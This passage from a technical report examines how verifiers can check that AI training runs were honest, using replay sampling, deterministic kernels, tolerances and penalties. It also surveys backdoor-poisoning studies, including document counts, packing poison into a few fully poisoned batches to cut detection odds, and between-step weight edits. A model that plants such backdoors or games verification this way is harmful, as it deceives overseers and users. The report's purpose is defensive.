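Unequal rates also make a clean result weaker evidence about the rest of the run. With equal rates, 1,000 clean checks exclude the possibility of more than about 300 false steps anywhere in the run. With the unequal rates, that limit falls to about 60 in the sensitive phase but rises to about 540 in the other 90,000 steps. A verifier who reported only the number of checks would therefore mislead readers.

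Checking some steps more often than others is useful if the verifier has good evidence about which steps the trainer gains most by faking and the trainer can't get the same benefit elsewhere. If a false step benefits the trainer equally everywhere, equal rates are the safest choice, because any step checked less often becomes the best place to cheat. If the benefit differs, the rates should rise in proportion to it, so that no part of the run is a more attractive place to cheat than another. The trainer will probably know or guess the rates, and may well know better than the verifier which steps matter.

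Ge and colleagues state the version of the formula with unequal rates only for a set of false steps fixed beforehand, and they used equal rates in all their experiments. With equal rates, the result also holds against a trainer who reacts to earlier checks, because the trainer must commit to each gradient before the draw that decides whether to check that step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues likewise treat adaptive weighting as an addition to their scheme that needs its own assumptions.

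Setting check rates from the trainer's own record, as the rule of replaying the largest updates does, is even riskier, because the trainer can reduce a false step's chance of being checked to zero. In the example, choosing 500 of the checks uniformly at random would give every step at least a 0.5 percent chance of being checked.

### Honest runs that fail

The calculations so far assume that the verifier rejects a run after one failed check. That rule works only if honest runs almost never contain a step that looks false, but large clusters make errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite large operators' reports of one silent hardware error, such as a flipped bit, per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B would have between 100 and 1,000 errors, each of which, on its own, looks exactly like deliberate tampering.

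Suppose an honest run of 100,000 steps has 120 such errors, each in a different step and each of which would fail a check. A verifier who checks 1,000 steps at random would find at least one of them 70 percent of the time, and so would reject most honest runs of this kind.

The verifier could instead reject a run only if five or more of the 1,000 checks fail. The honest run would then pass 99 percent of the time. But a run with 1,000 deliberately false steps would pass about 3 percent of the time, up from 0.004 percent, and one with 300 would pass about 80 percent of the time, up from 5 percent. The verifier would need a much larger sample to catch these dishonest runs as often as before. It could also investigate each failure, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list telling hardware errors apart from tampering as an unsolved problem, because a trainer might disguise deliberate changes as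 ordinary faults.

Ge and colleagues aim to reject at most one honest run in a thousand, and they tune their tolerances to meet that target for a specific pairing of hardware and software. They have a proper estimate of the rejection rate for only one fresh run, and it was well within the target. They have no such test for two of their three model families.

### Penalties and repeated audits

A detection probability of 10 percent sounds poor, but it may be enough to stop a trainer who would lose a lot by being caught. Let P be the probability of detection, G the trainer's gain from cheating and L the penalty. If the trainer keeps the gain even when the verifier catches it, cheating loses money on average when

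P · L > G

If the trainer also forfeits the gain, the condition is easier to meet:

P · L > (1 − P) · G

In the simplest case, a trainer skips work to save money. Suppose the run costs $100 million and the trainer fakes a fraction f of its steps, which saves f × $100 million. A verifier who checks one random step catches this with probability f. If the penalty is more than $100 million, the expected penalty exceeds the saving for any f. In principle, one check per run makes this kind of cheating unprofitable, provided that the trainer cares only about average profit, the verifier can collect the penalty, and honest runs do not fail the check by accident.

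People who outsource computation have long checked it by sampling. Jin and colleagues trace the practice of committing to results and then checking a sample to earlier methods for detecting whether remote computers had skipped tasks or made up answers. Later, volunteer computing projects, which spread large calculations over many people's machines, mixed in tasks with known answers to keep error rates down. Some payment schemes paid workers only after verifying that the work was complete, so customers could penalize cheaters by withholding payment instead of having to collect a fine. Those systems hand out separate tasks, so a worker who skips a few gains roughly the value of the computation saved. In training, each step feeds into the next, and a few false steps can be worth much more to the trainer than the computation they replace.

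Suppose a trainer gains $500 million from 100 false steps, perhaps by hiding something a regulator would have forbidden. With 1,000 random checks on 100,000 steps, the chance of catching the trainer is 63 percent. If the trainer keeps the gain when caught, the penalty must be about $790 million to deter it. If the trainer forfeits the gain, about $290 million is enough. If the trainer can make the same gain with ten false steps, the chance of catching it falls to about 10 percent, and the required penalties rise to roughly $5.2 billion and $4.7 billion.

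Ge and colleagues argue that a small number of false steps gains the trainer very little. In their tests, a trainer who falsified 50 steps to recover the accuracy lost to privacy noise gained less than one percentage point on every task but one, where the gain was about 2.3 points. They therefore accept that their scheme will often miss smaller amounts of cheating. If it checks a tenth of the steps, it will miss all ten of ten false steps 35 percent of the time. This reasoning depends on the estimate of the gain, which they based on three strategies, all aimed at accuracy. They don't claim that other strategies would gain as little. By their worst-case formula, a trainer who used the false steps to expose one person's data could weaken that person's privacy protection by a factor of hundreds.

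Repeated audits help most against a trainer that cheats habitually. A trainer that slips ten false steps into one run faces a 10 percent chance of detection. Over ten such runs, the chance that at least one audit catches it rises to 63 percent, the same as for 100 false steps in a single run. A trainer that is caught also loses the profits from any later runs.

Jin and colleagues intend their scheme for this kind of long relationship between a cloud provider and its customers. The random choice of blocks stays hidden until the audit, so a customer can audit again later with a new random choice, and the chance of detection grows with each audit. Customers can also benefit from one another's checks. If a provider falsifies 1 percent of the blocks in every job and 500 customers each check one random block, the chance that at least one customer finds a false block is over 99 percent. This deters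 the provider only if the customer who finds it tells the others.

Auditing the same run twice is no better than doing one larger audit. Two rounds of 1,000 fresh draws have about the same chance of catching a dishonest trainer as one round of 2,000, but the trainer has to keep the stored files for longer. Repeating the audit also doesn't help detect computation that the trainer left out of the record.

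Deterrence is weakest when a trainer needs to cheat only once. A company that gets a decisive lead from one dishonest run may not care about losing later business, and its penalty can't exceed what it is able to pay. Say the gain is worth $50 billion and the most anyone could collect from the company is $10 billion. If the verifier could also take the gain away, cheating would be unprofitable on average only if the chance of detection were above 83 percent. With 1,000 checks on 100,000 steps, that deters only a trainer who needs about 180 or more false steps. But the gain may be impossible to undo, because the company has already sold or copied the model or because a state has acquired a capability that its rivals can't take back. In that case, even certain detection after the run would leave the trainer $40 billion ahead. The verifier would have to catch the trainer during the run, which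 is a reason to draw and check steps window by window as training proceeds.

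## Can a replayed step be matched to the original, and can a false record pass?

The odds of catching a dishonest trainer by random sampling are calculated on the assumption that honest steps always pass their check and false steps always fail. Replay doesn't guarantee either. Two honest computations of the same step can produce slightly different weights, so a verifier who requires an exact match may reject an honest trainer, while one who accepts small differences may also accept a step that the trainer didn't compute as declared.

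### Why honest replays differ

Most numbers in AI training are floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of binary digits. Nearly every addition rounds its result, so the order of the additions can affect the answer. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, give the example of adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 with 32-bit numbers. Swapping the last two changes the total, which is about 23.38281, by about two millionths. Rounding the two totals to 16 bits makes the difference about 8,000 times as large, because one falls exactly on a rounding boundary and the other just above it. One becomes 23.375 and the other 23.390625.

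A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads and combines their partial results. GPU models differ in the number of cores and the size of their fast memory, so software divides the work differently on each. Threads also finish at slightly different times, and some kernels (the small programs that run on a GPU) add partial results in whatever order they arrive, so the answer can change even between runs on the same machine.

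*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists further reasons a replayed step may not match the original. Many chips can multiply two numbers and add a third in one instruction that rounds once, but a program may instead use separate instructions that round twice, and the choice varies between platforms. NVIDIA GPUs keep extremely small numbers by default, whereas Apple GPUs turn them into zero. Each platform has its own random number generator, so the same seed gives different numbers on different platforms. In a cluster, ordinary data-loading software hands out the examples in a different order when the number of GPUs changes, and the GPUs may combine their gradients in a different order too.

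Srivastava and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, on three types of NVIDIA GPU, using the same software version and random seed, with deterministic settings switched on. Repeated runs on the same type gave identical results, but each type produced a different model, with accuracies of 89.9, 90.2 and 90.7 percent. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), trained models can also generate different text when the GPU type, the number of GPUs or the batch size changes, even with identical weights, prompts and software.

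Donaghy and colleagues therefore distinguish determinism from reproducibility. A deterministic computation gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software, while a reproducible one gives the same result, bit for bit, on different hardware. Determinism is enough if the trainer reruns a step on its own GPUs to prepare a proof. A verifier who replays steps on a different kind of chip needs reproducibility, or has to accept some difference in the results.

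### Accepting small differences

The simplest remedy is a tolerance. In SciCheck, the scheme for checking scientists' training runs, the verifier replays a stretch of 50 steps and calculates

error = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

Here w is the weights at the start of the stretch, w′ is the recorded weights at the end, and ŵ is the weights the replay produces. The bars mean distance. The error is 0 if the replay matches the record exactly, and 1 if the recorded weights never changed. To set the tolerance, Nguyen and colleagues have the verifier replay stretches of its own honest training and multiply the largest error by ten, with a minimum of one ten-thousandth.

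Accepting replays within a tolerance requires no special software, but it makes hashes much less useful. Two files that differ in a single bit have unrelated hashes, so the verifier can't tell from the hashes whether a replay came close, and it needs the recorded weights for every stretch it checks. If replays are bit-exact, the verifier can compare its result with a 32-byte hash.

### Exact replay on the same kind of chip

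In the scheme of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the trainer reruns the sampled steps and must reproduce values whose hashes it has already published, so the replay has to be bit-exact. They replaced the kernels that add numbers in an unpredictable order with slower ones that use a fixed order, and measured the effect on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Each step took 1.6 percent longer with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9 percent longer with 4,096 and 8.2 percent longer with 8,192. On a $100 million run, the slowdown would add between $1.6 million and $8.2 million.

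Almost all of the delay came from the backward pass through attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. Deterministic kernels made this operation 23 to 82 percent slower, with larger slowdowns for longer sequences. *DASH* (2026) reports that deterministic mode can reduce throughput by up to 37.9 percent. Its better schedule for the same work speeds up the deterministic backward pass by up to 1.28 times.

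The range of 1.6 to 8.2 percent covers only one way of dividing a model among GPUs. The largest runs also use tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's matrices among the GPUs in one machine. These GPUs must add their partial results together at every layer, in an operation called all-reduce. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the fast version of this operation was not deterministic for messages above 128 megabytes. Two other settings were deterministic but reduced bandwidth by 64 and 89 percent.

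The team has not measured how much that would slow a whole run. The paper estimates that even the better setting could add 6 to 10 percent to the time for each step, but expects the effect to be small in practice because GPUs can communicate and compute at the same time. The team proposes writing a custom all-reduce with a fixed order for eight GPUs, which might remove the penalty. Until someone builds and tests it, the team's estimate of a few percent for frontier training is less certain than the measurements on eight GPUs suggest.

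### Exact replay on different chips

Srivastava and colleagues get identical results on different GPU types by recording how the trainer rounds. The trainer computes in 64-bit precision and rounds the output of every layer to 32 bits. Differences between chips usually affect only the extra digits, so rounding removes them. But occasionally a value is so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one chip rounds it up and the other rounds it down. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounds values near a midpoint, and the auditor copies that choice when it would have rounded the other way.

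With this method, every pairing of the three GPU types produced identical weights, both when training ResNet-50 from scratch and when fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The auditor needed only 20 to 25 of the logged choices per step, at most nine in a hundred million, but the trainer has to log them all because it can't predict which ones the auditor will need.

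For the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with only 512 tokens per step, the compressed log took up about 20 megabytes per step. The log grows with the outputs of the layers, and so with the amount of text. A step of four million tokens would need roughly 150 gigabytes, even for a model this small. The auditor follows some of the trainer's rounding choices, so a trainer who knew the auditor's GPU type could pick among models that differ in a few roundings. Srivastava and colleagues think this is too little freedom to plant a chosen behaviour, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

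*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) avoids rounding logs by fixing the order of the additions. Each entry of a matrix product is a separate sum, so only the additions within an entry need a fixed order. The paper's library, RepOps, performs those additions one after another, while the GPU computes different entries in parallel.

For large matrices, RepOps took about 35 percent longer than the usual software on one GPU type and 60 to 70 percent longer on another. Training a one-billion-parameter Llama model with RepOps took 67 percent longer on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 374 percent longer on the smaller T4. This version of RepOps worked only on a single GPU with 32-bit numbers, but large models train on many GPUs and mostly in 16-bit formats.

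Gensyn, a company building a network for decentralised machine learning, has since extended RepOps to clusters. In September 2026 it released Open-1B, a 1.6-billion-parameter language model it had trained on 48 GPUs. The new version keeps the data in the same order for any number of GPUs and fixes the order in which the GPUs combine their gradients. A single machine can therefore work through each GPU's share in turn and reproduce a step of the whole cluster bit for bit. According to Donaghy and colleagues, this works on NVIDIA and Apple GPUs and on ordinary processors. Gensyn published the training data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps.

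Exact reproducibility made training much slower at this scale. An optimised version of the same training recipe in PyTorch, the standard software, processed about 1.14 million tokens per second on the cluster. The reproducible version processed 217,500, about a fifth as many. The released run also hashed the whole model after every step, which lowered its speed to 169,400 tokens per second, about a seventh of the PyTorch speed. Donaghy and colleagues expect to eliminate most of the hashing time by moving the hashing onto the GPUs.

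They also had to change the model to keep the slowdown this low. On a single eight-GPU machine, the reproducible kernels for 16-bit numbers were 12 times slower than PyTorch, so the team used 8-bit integers for much of the computation. They could train on only a tenth of the tokens used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and Open-1B trails it on benchmarks. A company competing to build the best model would be unlikely to accept that loss in performance voluntarily.

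A volunteer with a single H100 could check a step, but slowly. If it ran at an eighth of the speed measured on the eight-GPU machine, it would need about 15 minutes per step. To check a step just before the next checkpoint, it would first have to replay the steps since the previous checkpoint, which could take about a day. Gensyn hopes that many auditors will each certify some steps until together they have covered the run, but until then only a sample of the steps will have been checked.

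### Keeping the whole software stack fixed

Any component that changes a rounding can make bit-exact replay fail, even one that nobody thinks of as part of the training recipe. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) points out how narrow the existing guarantees are. PyTorch's deterministic mode guarantees repeatable results only within one release on one platform, and it stops with an error if an operation has no deterministic version. Intel's math library gives repeatable results only if the program, processor instruction type and thread count stay the same, and fixing the instruction type can more than halve its speed.

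A verifier who wants to replay a step two years later therefore needs the same software release and possibly the same chip. The trainer needs to record more than its own code. In the scheme by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the committed description of a training step also names the hardware, the matrix-multiplication algorithm, the version of the attention kernel and the settings of the communication library. Some of these components come from chip makers who don't publish the code, as Arun and colleagues note about the NVIDIA library they compared RepOps with. If an update changes the order of additions, the trainer may not learn of it until a replay fails.

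RepOps is meant to reduce this dependence by defining the order, but every party then has to trust and maintain it. Donaghy and colleagues describe it as proprietary, so Open-1B's auditors rely on software from the company whose run they are checking. An independent implementation that produced the same bits would be better evidence.

Some trainers already have reasons besides checking to accept the overhead and maintenance of deterministic training. Deterministic runs are easier to debug, and *DASH* describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports that the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a large language model from China, is deterministic from end to end. In reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own outputs, small differences between the software that generates the text and the software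 that trains on it distort the updates. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) fixes the order of additions across GPUs to prevent this. *CertiSum* (2026) claims that training in a 4-bit number format gives identical results across platforms and ways of dividing the model.

Even a perfectly deterministic stack can't prevent hardware faults, and a bit-exact check fails on a flipped bit that would disappear within a tolerance.

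### Rerunning everything and settling the dispute

Once honest computers always get identical results, two parties can check each other. In Verde, a client gives the same training job to two or more providers, who each return a hash of the final model. If the hashes match, the client accepts the result. If they differ, at least one provider made a mistake or cheated, and a referee with little computing power finds out which.

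Suppose the job has 100,000 steps and each provider kept a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Each sends the referee the hashes of its 100 checkpoints. If the hashes agree at step 40,000 and differ at step 41,000, the providers rerun those 1,000 steps and hash every tenth result. The referee picks the first interval where the new hashes differ, and the providers rerun its ten steps and hash each one. After rerunning about 1 percent of the job, they have found the first step where they started from the same state and got different results. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the 100 checkpoints take up a few terabytes. Keeping only 20 reduces that to a few hundred gigabytes, but the providers may have to rerun 5 or 6 percent of the job.

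The referee can now settle the dispute by recomputing at most one operation instead of replaying the whole step. A training step is a long list of operations, such as matrix multiplications, and each provider has hashed the inputs and outputs of every one. The referee finds the first operation where the providers' lists differ. If they disagree about which operation comes next, the referee looks it up in the client's description of the model. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it to the earlier operation or checkpoint it came from. If they agree on the inputs but disagree on the output, the referee recomputes that operation. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

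This method requires bit-exact results. Without them, two honest providers with different GPUs would disagree almost from the start, and the referee would wrongly blame one of them.

Having a referee settle disputes between providers catches even a single false step, which a random sample would almost certainly miss. An honest provider who reruns the whole job will always get a different final hash, and the referee will trace the difference to the false step.

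At least one honest party has to rerun everything, which doubles the compute needed for training before any overhead for exactness. Two runs would take about 3.3 times as much compute as one ordinary run with the 67 percent overhead that Arun and colleagues measured on the A100, and ten times as much with a fivefold slowdown like Open-1B's. Proving every step would take far more, but for a frontier model the second party would still need a cluster about as large as the trainer's. Few organisations have one, and most of those that do are the trainer's competitors.

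The second party also needs the data and the model. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their version only works with auditors whom the trainer trusts with its weights. If all the providers agree on the same false result, the referee has no dispute to settle. Arun and colleagues therefore want providers that are unlikely to collude or to fail in the same way, for instance through a fault in a shared data centre. They also say somebody has to pay the providers for both the training and the dispute process.

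Srivastava and colleagues reduce the computation needed by rerunning the job only when a client is suspicious. The client hires an auditor, who repeats the training and, if the results differ, shows a judge where they diverge. The judge needs only enough computing power to check a small part of the run, and a trainer who refuses to cooperate fails the audit. Cryptographers call such schemes optimistic, because everyone assumes the result is correct until someone challenges it. If clients challenge one run in ten, the reruns add about 10 percent to the computation used for training across all runs. But the trainer has to do the extra work for exactness in every run, because it can't add the rounding logs or the fixed order afterwards. A dishonest run that nobody challenges also goes undetected.

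### What a tolerance gives away

Proof-of-Learning, the log that Jia and colleagues designed for replay, allows replayed weights to differ from the recorded ones within a tolerance. Several later papers describe attacks that produced records that passed its checks with less compute than honest training. These attacks broke the assumption that a record can match its replay within the tolerance only if somebody did the declared training. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the weakness to the allowance for hardware differences. A record that passes is still consistent with its replay wherever the verifier checked, but it is weak evidence that the trainer spent the compute or owns the model, although the log was designed partly to settle ownership.

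The tolerance can vary widely. For SciCheck's image classifier, whose GPU operations were not bit-reproducible, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 depending on the verifier's own reference run. The 0.84 tolerance is ten times the error in the verifier's honest replay, which missed by about 8 percent of the distance the weights had moved in at least one 50-step stretch. A check that loose still rejects a stretch in which the weights never moved, but not much else. A verifier whose reference run gave a tolerance of 0.05 would have applied a check about 17 times stricter to the same kind of network.

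A tolerance also limits the error in each stretch, but not in the run as a whole. Suppose the verifier lets each stretch deviate by 5 percent of the distance the weights move in it. If the deviations all point the same way, they could add up to 5 percent of the total distance the weights travel. That total can be far longer than the straight line from the first weights to the last, because successive updates partly cancel out. A dishonest trainer could therefore produce a model some distance from the honest one and still pass every check.

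If the verifier sets the tolerance too tight, it will reject honest trainers. Replaying shorter stretches allows a tighter tolerance but requires more storage. Exact replay needs no tolerance, but even an exact match doesn't prove which data the trainer used, because different batches can in principle produce the same update.

### Statistics, replay and fabricated runs

Replay with a tolerance can still catch crude dishonesty, and SciCheck is the most detailed test of how well this works. Retraining the scientist's model would not show whether the original run was honest, because two honest runs from different random starts end with different weights. Nguyen and colleagues therefore replayed ten random stretches of the run and added a check that appears to need less computation, on statistics the scientist reports for every step, such as the loss and gradient size.

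To judge those statistics, the verifier trains its own reference model on part of the data and uses the results to train a second model that recognises unusual patterns. It also calculates the "effective signal", which measures how far the entries of a gradient point in the same direction:

η = (mean of the entries)² / (mean of the squared entries)

If a trainer flips the sign of a fraction s of the entries, the squares stay the same but the mean is multiplied by 1 − 2s. The effective signal then falls to (1 − 2s)² of its value in an honest run, which is 64 percent when a tenth of the signs are flipped and 16 percent when three-tenths are. The verifier rejects any run with less than 40 percent of the reference model's signal, so it should catch a run with three-tenths of the signs flipped but miss one with a tenth flipped.

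The team tested three kinds of small network with roughly 100,000, 300,000 and 500,000 parameters. One separated signals from background in particle-physics data, one distinguished cats from dogs, and one compressed and reconstructed handwritten digits. The main experiment had 1,620 runs, and another 1,080 tested how the verifier's own training affected the results. Dishonest scientists flipped gradient signs, corrupted some of the training data or fabricated the last part of the run, at rates of 10, 30 and 50 percent.

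Nguyen and colleagues report the results as F1 scores, which combine the share of dishonest runs caught with the share of rejections that were correct. A perfect score is 1. With 15 honest runs for every five dishonest ones, a verifier who rejected everything would score 0.40.

| Network | F1, statistics and replay | Honest runs rejected | F1, statistics alone after tuning | Time to retrain once | Time for full verification | Time for replay alone |
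|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | 0.966 | 0% | 0.558 | 24.8 s | 51.6 s | 0.38 s |
| Cats and dogs | 0.906 | 4.4% | 0.433 | 7.0 s | 12.0 s | 0.88 s |
| Digits | 0.976 | 0% | 0.609 | 6.2 s | 14.6 s | 0.34 s |

The times are for the 300,000-parameter networks. Across all sizes, full verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as one retraining, mainly because the verifier has to train the reference model.

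The statistics caught sign flips about as the formula predicts. They caught every run with 30 or 50 percent of the signs flipped, but at 10 percent they caught none on two of the networks and 29 percent on the third. They could not detect fabricated runs, because the scientist had filled the gap with normal-looking numbers based on genuine training. Given a random fabricated run and a random honest one, the best detector rated the fabricated run as more suspicious at most 56 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 percent. No choice of threshold can make such a detector reliable. The weakness comes from relying on numbers that the scientist reports, so a scientist who copied the statistics of a separate honest run would also pass.

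Replay caught every run with flipped signs or corrupted data, because those faults affected every step and so every stretch the verifier drew. It accepted some fabricated runs, at roughly the rates the sampling formula predicts for ten draws, but no other dishonest runs. If a tenth of a run is fabricated, the formula requires replaying 29 stretches for a 95 percent chance of detection, which would take only one to four seconds.

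SciCheck's compute-heavy statistics therefore added almost nothing to these results. Replay alone did as well as the full scheme on two networks and slightly better on the cats and dogs, with an F1 score of 0.922, because the statistics wrongly rejected some honest runs there. Replay took between 1.5 and 13 percent of the time needed to retrain the model, and that share would shrink in longer runs, since the verifier always replays 500 steps. A verifier who dropped the statistics would still need to do some honest training itself to set the tolerance, but probably not a full run. The statistics may still be useful when the scientist has kept no checkpoints.

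The largest of these networks had half a million parameters, and each type was trained on only one dataset. A large language model might need a different tolerance, and calibrating for the rounding differences of a whole cluster could be much harder. The dishonest scientists also did not try to build records that would survive replay, as the attackers of Proof-of-Learning did, so the high scores show only that replay catches scientists who skip the training without trying to fool the check.

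## How many dishonest steps are enough to change a model?

Replaying 1 percent of a run will almost always catch a trainer who fakes thousands of steps but will usually miss one who fakes five. Missing five steps would matter little if they could barely change a model. Most evidence on how small a harmful change can be comes from research on data poisoning, in which someone slips harmful documents into the training data.

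Research on data poisoning usually assumes an outside attacker who posts text on websites that AI developers will later copy. A dishonest trainer could also poison a model by training on a few documents that are not in the declared dataset. Every step that uses one of these documents is false, because replaying it on the declared batch gives a different result. If the trainer puts the documents in the declared dataset instead, no step is false and every replay passes, however harmful the documents are.

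### How many documents a backdoor needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025) tested whether poisoning a larger model takes more poisoned documents. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using training compute efficiently, so the largest of these got over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The other half had 600 million or 2 billion parameters and were trained on half or double that amount. The team placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the text and trained each combination of model size, text amount and poison count three times.

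The poisoned documents trained the model to have a backdoor, meaning that it wrote gibberish only when a chosen trigger was in the prompt. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. To measure success, the team compared the perplexity of the model's output (roughly, how unpredictable the text is) with and without the trigger. Text was already noticeably garbled at an increase of 50.

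With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. With 100, it failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. Whether the backdoor worked depended on the number of poisoned documents the model had trained on, and the amount of clean text made little difference.

Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to plant, and a model with 13 billion parameters is far smaller than the leading models. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In smaller experiments, they planted a different backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text gradually weakened it, and a simulated round of safety training almost removed it.

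Harder behaviours seem to need far more poison. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a backdoor that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then turned them into agents through three stages of clean training. With 250 poisoned documents, the finished agents never ran the command. In a single training run with 2,500 documents, a 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4 percent of test prompts. When poison made up 0.1 percent of the text, or roughly 500,000 documents, the figure was 93 percent for a trigger that looked like an ordinary file path and 10.5 percent for a rare string of symbols.

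In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. At every size, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to succeed more than 80 percent of the time. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, using a backdoor that makes the model misuse its tools. The model never learned the backdoor reliably from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the data. Success became common from about 1,000.

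Results differ on whether poisoning lasts better in larger models. In Hu and colleagues' main experiments, larger models kept the backdoor better through later training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the reverse for a subtler poison that made models favour one named entity over another. After instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect, while models of 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15 percent. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity to poison also changes during training. The figure of 250 documents comes from tests of one simple behaviour, so a verifier can't treat it as a general threshold.

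### Turning documents into steps

Suppose a verifier replays 1,000 random steps of a 100,000-step run. If the trainer scatters 250 undeclared documents over the run, about 250 steps are false, and the verifier has a 92 percent chance of replaying at least one of them.

Since 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor however long the run is, 1,000 random checks on a run of a million steps would catch at least one of them only 22 percent of the time. A verifier who worries about backdoors should check a fixed share of the steps, so that the number of checks grows with the run.

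These odds hold only if a replay reveals a single swapped document. An exact replay does, because any change to the batch changes some bits of the result, but a replay with a tolerance may not. Hu and colleagues used batches of about 786,000 tokens, enough for over 450 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. Swapping one of them may move the weights by less than the tolerance, so the verifier could replay a false step and still accept it.

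The trainer could also pack the poison into a few steps. By length, 250 documents would fit into a single batch of that size, but packing them together makes each one less effective. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints and optimizer states, and varied the share of poisoned examples in each batch. They used the backdoor that switches the model from English to German. When the share was higher, it took more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate. They suspect that a model has to take several steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

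In the most extreme test, every example in a batch was poisoned. The backdoor was strong after four such batches, whether the model had previously trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches. Each batch had 1,024 examples, so the four contained about 4,100 poisoned examples, 16 times as many as the 250 documents in the other experiment. But a verifier who samples steps would have only four false steps to find.

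Souly and colleagues also fitted a curve to these results:

success rate = 0.0047^(0.37^β)

The paper describes β as the number of poisoned samples, but the formula matches the paper's results only if β is the number of fully poisoned batches. On that reading, the backdoor works 14 percent of the time after one batch, 48 percent after two, 76 percent after three and 90 percent after four.

The table gives the chance that replaying 1 percent of the steps would include at least one false step.

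| How the poison enters the run | False steps | Chance of drawing one | Did the backdoor work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 documents scattered (gibberish) | about 250 | 92% | Yes |
| 500 documents scattered (gibberish) | about 500 | 99.3% | Yes |
| Four fully poisoned batches (switch to German) | 4 | 4% | Yes, before any further training |
| 2,500 documents scattered (run a command) | about 2,500 | over 99.99% | On 1.4% of prompts |
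| 0.1% of all text, packed into full batches (run a command) | about 122 | 71% | Nobody has tested this |

The last two rows use the 4-billion-parameter model that Hu and colleagues trained for about 122,000 steps. They scattered the poison at random. When it made up 0.1 percent of the text, an average batch contained about four poisoned documents, so almost any replayed step would have been false. Sampling therefore looks much stronger against complicated backdoors than against simple ones, unless packing also works for complicated ones.

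To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of four false steps, the verifier would have to replay a random 53 percent of the run. It can use its effort better by always replaying the last steps, where poison has less time to fade. When Souly and colleagues poisoned five batches near the end of Pythia's training and then continued with clean data, the backdoor faded slowly but was still partly effective after about 1,000 more steps. Replaying the last 1,000 of Pythia's 143,000 steps would add only 0.7 percent to the compute and would catch every false step among them. The verifier would still need random checks on the rest of the run, where a few steps packed with poisoned data would probably escape.

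All these counts are for people who could only add documents. A dishonest trainer also controls the learning rate and the weights, so it may need fewer false steps.

### Changes that belong to no step

A trainer can also alter a model without making any step false. Suppose the record gives the weights at the start and end of each step. The trainer computes step 40,000 honestly and records the result. It then edits the weights, records the edited version as the start of step 40,001, and computes that step honestly too. A verifier who replayed each of the 100,000 steps from its recorded starting weights would find nothing wrong.

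As in SciCheck, the verifier can detect the edit by comparing the hash at the end of step 40,000 with the hash at the start of step 40,001. It has to compare every pair of neighbouring steps, because checking a random 1 percent of them would miss a single edit 99 percent of the time. Checking them all takes almost no compute. Replaying a step can produce rounding differences, but an honest trainer only copies the weights from one step to the next, so its hashes match exactly and the verifier needs no tolerance.

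The first recorded weights must also match the declared starting point, and the last must match the model that the trainer releases. Otherwise, the trainer could train honestly and then release a different model. An honest trainer may change weights outside normal training steps, for example by averaging several checkpoints. It must record each such operation as a separate step, or the chain of recorded weights will break there.

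Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues commit to each state only once, so the end of one step is also the start of the next, with no gap between them. A trainer who edits the weights between steps then has to record the edit as the result of a step, which makes the record of that step false. The same is true if each step has separate start and end hashes and the verifier checks that every end hash matches the next start hash. In both designs, the trainer can still record the edited weights as the output of step 40,000, and a verifier who replays 1 percent of the steps has only a 1 percent chance of noticing.

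Checking every link requires a fingerprint of the weights at every step, which can slow training. Hashing the whole model after each step cut the training speed of Gensyn's Open-1B by 22 percent.

### A cheaper fingerprint at every step

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) propose a fingerprint that takes less computation than a full hash. They want to let researchers prove how they trained the models in their papers, and they run a public leaderboard for certified runs.

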